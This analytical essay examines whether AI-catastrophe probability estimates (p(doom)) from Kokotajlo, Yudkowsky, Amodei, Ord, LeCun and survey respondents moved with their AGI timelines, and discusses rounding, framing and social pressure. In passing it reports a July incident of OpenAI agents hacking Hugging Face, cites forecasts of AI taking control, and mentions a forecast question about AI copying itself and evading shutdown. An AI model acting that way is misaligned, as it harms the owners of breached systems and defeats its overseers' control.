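In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. His median forecast for AGI at the time was 2027. He gave 70% again in a podcast interview in July 2026, when his median forecast for superintelligence was 2029.

The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) advertised its interview with Kokotajlo as giving a 70% chance of human extinction. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, points out that Kokotajlo corrected this in the interview, where he said he meant a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, with extinction as one possible result. His 2024 and 2026 figures are therefore fairly comparable, as both include disasters that some people survive.

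Between the two statements, his date moved about two years later and his risk estimate stayed the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a two-year change should have had little effect on the estimate. If the change moved 20 percentage points of arrival probability from the late 2020s into the 2030s, Lifland's 2022 conditional risks, which fall by five points between those periods, would lower the total risk by one point (0.20 × 5). The much steeper Metaculus figures would lower it by about four (0.20 × 22). Someone who gives estimates in multiples of ten would probably say 70% both times.

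An estimate from January 2026, when his date was latest, would be a better test, but Kokotajlo did not give one when he changed the date. eWeek noted that the January update did not predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview from September 2025, he expected AGI in 2029 and terrible consequences by default, so the later date had not made him noticeably less worried.

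Any large rise in his estimate would have come well before the *New York Times* interview, because his date moved 20 years closer during 2020 alone, four years earlier. Hamamoto reports him saying that people knew him as cheerful and optimistic until his timelines began to collapse that year. He was recalling his mood, not his estimate, but this is better evidence of a link between his timelines and his estimate than the steady 70% is evidence against one.

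In 2023 Kokotajlo discussed an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that fairly basic safety measures might be enough to avoid disaster. Kokotajlo gave that approach about a 10% chance of success, while the person he was debating gave it roughly 80%. Kokotajlo attributed the gap mainly to timelines, because he expected events to move too quickly for companies to adopt even basic measures.

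#### What he thinks a slowdown would achieve

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which he and his colleagues published in 2026, proposes that the United States and China agree to slow AI research, make it transparent and spread the technology widely. Under the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of around 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he still saw about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under the plan, and that he and his colleagues saw a 5% to 20% chance of something like the plan happening.

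These numbers show how much difference he thinks a well-used decade could make. If his overall risk is 70% and the plan has a 10% chance, the risk without it is

(70% − 0.10 × 15%) / 0.90 ≈ 76%.

The plan would cut the risk to about a fifth of that. (The calculation assumes that the 15% and the 70% refer to the same outcome, which is only roughly true.)

That doesn't mean he should have cut his estimate when his AGI date slipped. Under the plan, researchers spend the extra years studying AI systems that are already close to human level, and companies have to publish how they train them. A delay that happens only because AGI is harder to build than expected brings neither advantage. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take far longer than three months once AI is near superintelligence, and that even ten years might not be enough if only humans did the research. Someone who believes that, and who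 expects companies to race through the last stage, has little reason to be less worried if the race starts in 2030 rather than 2027.

Rodriguez and Cox give his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he expected automated coding slightly sooner than he had in April, and that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. That spring he and Lifland had put the pace at roughly 65%. In the same July interview he said that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. That is consistent with his 70% estimate, but also with 55% or 90%, so it doesn't show whether the earlier date had made him more worried.

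#### Lifland and a forum writer

Lifland's timeline shortened much more than Kokotajlo's after 2021, but his risk figures are harder to compare. His September 2022 table implied about a 50% risk from AGI arriving at any date. Six months later, Astral Codex Ten listed him at 35% without stating a time limit. He could have held the same view both times if the 35% covered only the next few decades. If it had no deadline, he had become more optimistic, though his timeline during those months is not on record either.

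One forum writer lowered their estimate from about 5% to about 1% as timelines lengthened in 2025, calling both numbers a matter of "vibes". One reason was that later AGI dates left more time for regulation. The writer also cited growing public hostility to AI and signs that revenue would spread across many companies, which would make it harder for one of them to dominate.

Longer timelines alone could hardly justify a fivefold fall. Even on the Metaculus figures, moving every arrival date from the late 2020s to the 2030s would lower the risk from 50% to 28%, a reduction of a little less than half. A reader objected that the writer's list of reasons, which included some for more worry, did not explain such a large drop.

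### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had almost no room to raise his estimate, which Astral Codex Ten put at more than 90% in 2023. If he had been 95% sure that someone would build superintelligence, and 95% sure that it would kill everyone if it were built, his total would have been about 90%. Becoming certain that someone would build it would have added only about five points.

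Changes to estimates near 100% look bigger when measured by the chance of survival. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points to the risk but cuts the chance of survival from one in ten to one in a hundred. People rarely report their estimates that precisely, so Yudkowsky could change his mind substantially and still give a figure such as "over 90%".

It isn't clear that his timeline shortened, because he has avoided giving one. One commenter tried to reconstruct it from his public remarks. In 2021 he seemed to expect AGI well before 2050. In 2022 he wrote that a child born in 2023 had a fair chance of living to start kindergarten, and he later bet on the site Manifold that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, at odds of up to 40%. The commenter estimated his median at about 2029, with a very wide range. But he could have made all of these statements even if his median had been 2029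 all along.

With a 2030 deadline, he would have had plenty of room to go up from 40%. But a bet on extinction is poor evidence of what he believed, because it can never pay out.

Yudkowsky's main claim is also conditional. He expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, and thinks only a worldwide ban would reliably prevent this. His overall probability should therefore depend heavily on whether governments will agree to a ban and very little on whether superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 or 2045.

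### Amodei, Musk, Ord and LeCun

People often cite four other prominent figures as having steady views. Of these, only Yann LeCun clearly shortened his timeline while his estimate stayed the same.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% (2023) | 25% (2025) | Slightly later |
| Elon Musk | 10% to 20% (2024) | About 20% (2025) | Always a few years away |
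| Toby Ord | 10% within 100 years (2020) | No new number (2024) | No comparable later date |
| Yann LeCun | Near zero (2023) | Near zero | Decades, then perhaps one decade |

Amodei said in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be 10% to 25%. In 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase vague enough to cover the same disasters. The 2025 figure is at the top of his earlier range and over 40% higher than its midpoint of 17.5%, though people usually treat it as no change.

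Amodei's timeline didn't shorten between 2023 and 2025. In August 2023 he thought an AI resembling a generally well-educated human could arrive in two or three years, in 2025 or 2026. By 2025 Anthropic was predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, which was a more demanding standard and a slightly later date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true. Because Amodei already thought AGI was close in 2023, his risk estimate is roughly what we would expect if risk estimates were linked to timelines.

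Amodei seems to have become more concerned since then about how fast AI is advancing. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which according to Hamamoto argues that the industry should deliberately slow the growth of AI's abilities. He was responding to AI's growing ability to improve itself and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The first concerns timelines and the second conditional risk, so even if he had given a higher probability of catastrophe that month, it would not have been clear which development had raised it.

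Musk is an even worse test. In March 2024 he said he agreed with Hinton that there was a 10% or 20% chance of AI ending humanity, and in February 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20%. But he had already predicted in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in under five years, so shorter timelines gave him no new reason to worry. His predicted date has since moved later. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass the smartest human within about two years, and in January 2026 he expected it that year or the next.

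Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He started from the view, common among experts, that AI had a roughly even chance of surpassing people at almost every task during that century. His estimate therefore implied a risk of about 20% if AI did surpass people.

If shorter timelines had led Ord to raise the chance of such AI arriving this century to 90%, and he had kept the conditional risk at 20%, his estimate would have risen to 18%. To stay at 10%, he would have had to cut the conditional risk to about 11% (10/90).

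When Ord reviewed the book's risks in 2024, he described changes in both directions and no clear trend for AI overall. Developers had moved from agents that learned by playing games to language models that absorb human ideas from text, and governments had begun to take the danger seriously, but companies had begun to race one another. His original estimate had already allowed for people taking the danger more seriously, so he had less reason than others to lower it when they did. Without an updated estimate from him of the chance that advanced AI arrives, it is unclear how much added risk the favorable changes had to offset.

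LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI, keeps a list of well-known people's estimates. According to that list, he thinks an AI catastrophe is less likely than an asteroid wiping people out. In 2023 he described human-level AI as decades away. In October 2024 he wrote that it would take several years if not a decade, and that he and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not really disagree about the date.

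His reasons for calm did not depend on AGI being far off. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that engineers will give AI its goals and build in limits on how it pursues them, and that AI could even save humanity from extinction. If someone thinks human-level AI has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, then raising the chance that it arrives by 2035 from 10% to 60% raises the risk of catastrophe by that date from 0.001% to 0.006%. That is a sixfold rise, but people would round both numbers to zero in conversation.

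## Why stated probabilities can fail to follow timelines

Some people keep giving the same catastrophe probability after coming to expect AGI much sooner, possibly for reasons unrelated to their views about the danger. People form these numbers partly by feeling, round them heavily and think about how the numbers will sound in public. A group's average also depends on who answers. These explanations predict different things, and some have much better evidence than others.

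### Dangers that don't feel real yet

When an AI company releases a model like GPT-4, many people who had not worried about AI try it and become much more worried. In his May 2023 essay, Carlsmith pointed out that this makes sense only if they learned something new. If the model was about as good as they had expected, they should have been just as worried before they tried it.

Carlsmith blamed the gap between accepting a claim and feeling that it is real, and used himself as an example. A friend told him that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. Months later, when researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who threw a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town, it still felt like news to him.

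His argument depends on a rule of probability. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates a person expects to hold later, with each one counting in proportion to its chance. Suppose someone in 2023 sees an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate should already be

(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%.

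Before GPT-6 arrives, though, they might guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise their estimate only to 20%, and so give 18% today. A bookmaker could exploit this mistake by asking them to commit now to a sale that happens only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. They would sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They would agree because they expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, but when they had to sell, they would value it at $50.

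The rule also limits how likely a large increase can be. If someone's estimate is *p* and they think there is a chance *c* that it will grow at least *x*-fold, the average of their possible future estimates is at least *c* × *x* × *p*, since none of those estimates can be negative. That average must equal *p*, so *c* can't exceed 1/*x*. Nobody should expect more than a 50% chance that their estimate will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold.

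A very low estimate therefore implies great confidence that it will stay low. The philosopher David Thorstad once gave 0.00002%, which allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that his estimate will ever reach 0.2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, seven of 163 forecasters put the risk of AI extinction at exactly zero, according to Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Under the rule, those seven should be certain that no evidence will ever raise their estimates.

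Carlsmith found the same problem in his own 2021 estimate of 5%. The estimate allowed for the chance that dangerous systems would never arrive. It therefore implied that if he were faced with machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that there would be no catastrophe. He actually expected to be very scared, so he decided that 5% was too low. This helps explain why his estimate later rose by more than an earlier arrival date could account for.

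People can shorten their timelines by studying a graph, but they may not revise their risk estimates until they use the systems they forecast from it. If so, timelines should shorten first, and risk estimates should jump when people use the new systems, even among those who foresaw them. The 2023 AI Impacts survey is evidence against this, at least for machine-learning researchers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the previous survey and the forecast date had moved 13 years closer, but the extinction estimates hardly changed.

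Carlsmith allows for the opposite reaction. People get used to AI quickly, and a machine that passes coding interviews may not seem frightening to someone whose daily life hasn't changed. But if the explanation allows for both a jump and no jump, neither result can count against it.

A fairer test would record in advance how people expect to react. The institute did this with the sceptics in its 2023 study, as its research director explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that evaluators would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. They expected such a finding to raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That satisfies the rule, which would allow up to a 10% chance of a tenfold rise. If evaluators did find this and the sceptics then raised their estimate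 to 20%, the sceptics would have made the mistake Carlsmith describes.

### When growing worry is reasonable

A person can consistently expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits this example to Katja Grace of AI Impacts. A boat is heading down a river, and a passenger sees an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill everyone on board, so the risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that no sign appears and the risk rises to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign appears and the risk falls to zero:

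(0.8 × 10%) + (0.2 × 0%) = 8%.

The passenger should expect to grow more worried, even though they will probably survive. The same is true of someone who thinks AGI by 2070 is likely but not certain, and that it would carry a small risk of catastrophe. Each year without a slowdown in AI progress is like another stretch of river without a sign. But this can justify only a small increase in worry. If a passenger's estimate of the risk jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears, most of the jump must have another cause.

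A past trend is hard to judge by the rule, because the rule concerns the average over all the ways events might have gone, and only one of them happened. Thousands of forecasters don't help much, since they all saw the same GPT-4. If it was better than expected, nearly all of them could reasonably have become more worried at once.

The rule also applies only to one person's probability of one event. It doesn't restrict averages from two surveys with different respondents, or answers to a rolling question, which covers different years each time it is asked.

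Carlsmith himself doubts that people's probabilities are precise enough to apply the rule strictly. He imagines asking someone for the chance that the next US president will be a potato. They might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then one in 10⁴⁰, a ten-billion-fold increase, because they are guessing. Grace suggested to him that people may keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time, so their answers change depending on which part they are considering. Carlsmith also warns against defending an old estimate just to be consistent, and says that someone who said 0.1% last year and now believes 10% should admit the mistake.

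### Round numbers

When most people answer 1%, 5% or 10%, the median can stay the same even if many of them change their answers. If 30 of 100 respondents say 1%, 40 say 5% and 30 say 10%, then 19 of those who say 5% could double their answers to 10% and the median would still be 5%, though the mean would rise from 5.3% to about 6.3%.

Rounding can also make a median look more certain than it is. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that rounding probably bunches the tournament's answers together, which gives the median a narrow margin of error even when opinions are far apart.

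The August 2020 survey of safety researchers required respondents to round their estimates. Above 10%, the answer options increased in steps of five percentage points, so someone whose estimate had risen from 10% to 12% would still have had to choose 10%.

Rounding could easily hide a small rise in the estimated probability that AI ever causes a catastrophe. But shorter timelines should produce a large rise in the estimated probability of a catastrophe within ten years, so rounding would be a poor explanation if a group's timelines shortened a lot and its ten-year estimates stayed flat.

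Even when people round their answers, a small rise in the probabilities they hold should raise the mean of a large sample, because some people will be close enough to the next round number to move up to it. The means in the AI Impacts surveys did not clearly rise, so rounding doesn't explain the flat median very well.

### The same people, asked another way

The most striking evidence about how people choose these numbers comes from the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. It then showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "a 1-in-X chance".

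| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although participants had learned nothing about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed two things at once, so either the odds format or the examples could have caused the drop. Commenters on its announcement proposed testing the two changes separately. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and another would see common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

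In a later round, the institute removed the smallest probabilities from its examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several participants then chose the smallest number still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or just wanted to say that the risk was tiny. In the second case, their answers depended mostly on which examples the institute had shown them.

Prominent people may use numbers in this loose way too. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked if she meant 0%, she said the risk was not zero but maybe 15%.

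Examples can also raise estimates. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to his answer of about one in 50,000. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a larger experiment with questions like this, whose answers are known, to see which format gives the most accurate estimates. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that the format affects accuracy.

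By September 2024 the institute had not tested the odds format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. A commenter replied that even a far smaller effect could change their estimates a thousandfold.

If many people use 5% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about", their answers should stay steady through large changes in timelines but change a lot when the question is reworded. Machine-learning researchers' answers fit this fairly well. In the AI Impacts surveys, mentioning loss of control in the question changed answers more than a year in which timelines shortened by 13 years.

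But the institute's 2026 expert panel is evidence against it. Those experts gave a much higher probability of catastrophe for rapid progress than for slow progress, and they would have had no reason to do so if they meant only "unlikely." Experts may connect speed with danger mainly when a question asks about them together, which could explain why the link is missing from surveys that ask about dates and risks separately. However, seeing both scenarios may also have encouraged panelists to give a different answer for each.

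A person's stated probability may also reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. People have no reason to change that part of their estimate when AGI seems closer. The institute could check this by asking the same people about AI and nuclear war again. If only their AI estimates had risen, a general outlook would not explain the increase.

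Outlook can't fully explain stated probabilities, because the most worried people don't expect every kind of disaster. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Geological records provide some guidance on these risks.

### New respondents and old figures

An average estimate can change because different people are responding, even if no one has changed their mind. Suppose 100 researchers' estimates average 30%, and each researcher then raises their estimate by a fifth, bringing the average to 36%. If 100 newcomers with an average estimate of 10% join the field, the combined average is 23%, which is lower than the original 30% even though all the original researchers are more worried.

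AI Impacts also added new groups of researchers when it widened its survey in 2023, and the 2022 tournament lost 51% of its experts, compared with 19% of its superforecasters. Losses that large could shift a group's median between rounds even if nobody changed their estimate.

One commenter suspected that the tournament had attracted unusual experts. Superforecasters already saw themselves as people who make forecasts in their spare time. For an expert, spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world was a much odder choice, and it might appeal to people who are open to unorthodox ideas, including ideas about AI risk. The commenter proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison, but nobody appears to have done so.

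If a survey's average moved only because different people answered, the average among those who answered both times would stay the same, so newcomers could not be the explanation if the repeat respondents' average moved just as much as the overall average.

Public lists of estimates tend to hide changes of view because old entries stay on them. In September 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) listed the p(doom) of five well-known people without dates, outcomes or time limits. It gave Dario Amodei's as 10% to 25%, his range from 2023, although he had said 25% in 2025. A reader who compared this list with one from 2023 would conclude that his view had not changed.

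Details also change when others repeat an estimate. Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction "within the next decade", but Shendruk restated it as the chance of destruction by 2030. That moves the deadline six years earlier and makes Hubinger's claim much more extreme.

Lists of stated probabilities leave out people who refuse to give a number, many of them sceptics. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches about extinction from AI more credible than anyone else's. People who hold that view rarely publish a probability. If a worried colleague publishes one for the first time, the average on a list can rise even though nobody has changed their mind.

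A recently quoted probability may not be a new estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Hinton was mostly accepting a number already in circulation rather than working out a new one.

### Sounding moderate in 2021

When Rob Bensinger surveyed AI safety researchers in 2021, he suspected that the most worried among them were keeping quiet in public. He argued that calling a risk likely, rather than unlikely but serious, makes people sound like doomsday prophets instead of careful scientists. The most worried researchers might also fear causing a panic or a race to build AI first.

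One researcher who had taken the August 2020 survey described feeling this pressure. They were uneasy about giving 65% to outcomes they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, though they answered honestly. They had also noticed that they gave unusually low chances of transformative AI arriving within ten years when talking to people who might be put off. The pressure could therefore lead people to understate how soon they expect transformative AI, as well as how much risk they see.

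If there was strong pressure against giving high estimates publicly, people should have given lower estimates under their own names than in anonymous surveys. The evidence from 2021 is mixed. Bensinger's anonymous respondents gave higher estimates than most of the 15 or so that one reader had collected from earlier sources, many of them public statements. But three earlier anonymous surveys on similar questions had produced much lower estimates than his, so anonymity alone doesn't lead to high estimates.

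Stated timelines could shorten before stated risk estimates rise, whatever people privately believe, if social pressure eases on one before the other. For example, it may have become respectable to say that AGI was close before it became respectable to say that it would probably kill people. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could ask the same people for both estimates, anonymously and by name, over several years.

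### The marketing charge in 2026

By 2026 critics were more likely to complain that people exaggerated the danger. Shendruk thinks it very likely that someone benefits from the hype when AI insiders talk about extinction. She argues that such talk distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake scams, and from the question of who profits from them. Critics quoted by Scientific American had made a similar complaint about earlier warnings, naming discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as the neglected problems.

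Harford sees the figures as part of a long history of predictions that serve a purpose other than forecasting. Some are small talk, and some bring attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. He had little success with this method, but he was very successful at advertising the forecasts that came true.

Shendruk's own list counts against marketing as the explanation for the high figures, because the people with the most to sell tend to give lower figures than those with less to sell. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is listed at "more than 0%" and Amodei at 10% to 25%. The two highest figures come from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety (over 80%), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development banned (over 95%).

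Anonymous answers, which respondents could not use to impress an audience, support the same conclusion. In Bensinger's survey, staff at MIRI, which had no AI product to sell, saw far more risk from misaligned AI than OpenAI staff did.

This is a good reply to the claim that people invent high figures to sell AI, but a weaker one to the claim that companies benefit from those figures. A company can profit from its employees' sincere fears if investors conclude that its technology must be powerful. But that would affect which figures the public hears more than it would affect what anyone believes.

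### Are the numbers worth tracking?

Shendruk's main objection is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and centuries of records, and air safety analysts have a hundred years of crash data, but there are no past AI-caused extinctions to base an estimate on. She argues that averaging experts' estimates only combines many baseless numbers into one, and that a new survey would only collect newer hunches. On this view, neither flat nor rising estimates need an explanation.

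Harford is more sympathetic to forecasting in general. He notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert predictions by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, but this method is not much use for human extinction. A forecast can also be correct without addressing the important question. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Laptops and games consoles met much of that demand. In the same way, nobody can learn from a p(doom) figure which dangers to prevent or how.

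The public survey gives this criticism some support. Before seeing any examples, college graduates recruited online gave estimates between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

Karger defends the numbers by arguing that people already rely on unstated ones. When politicians hold a hearing on AI and extinction, they assume the risk is large enough to matter but seldom say how large they think it is. Rodriguez added that someone who calls the risk "high" might mean 2%, 40% or 80%. Karger compared the institute's work to surveys of professional economic forecasters, who have regularly predicted inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Those surveys show how expectations change, even when the forecasts turn out wrong.

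The lack of past extinctions makes the estimates less reliable as forecasts, but they can still accurately report what people believe, so researchers can use them to track whether people became more worried. The experiment with odds and percentages raises a more serious problem, because it suggests that many members of the public had no settled number in mind.

Rewards may help people think harder about their answers. Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-range questions. One group earned money for accuracy, one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say, and one had no reward for accuracy. Both rewarded groups did better than the third, by about the same amount. Public statements of p(doom) almost never come with either kind of reward.

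Harford prefers forecasts of smaller disasters, which people can check. Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to a tenth of the world's population. In autumn 2026 the systems put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Because those deadlines are close, shorter timelines should change the estimates a lot, and people will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years.
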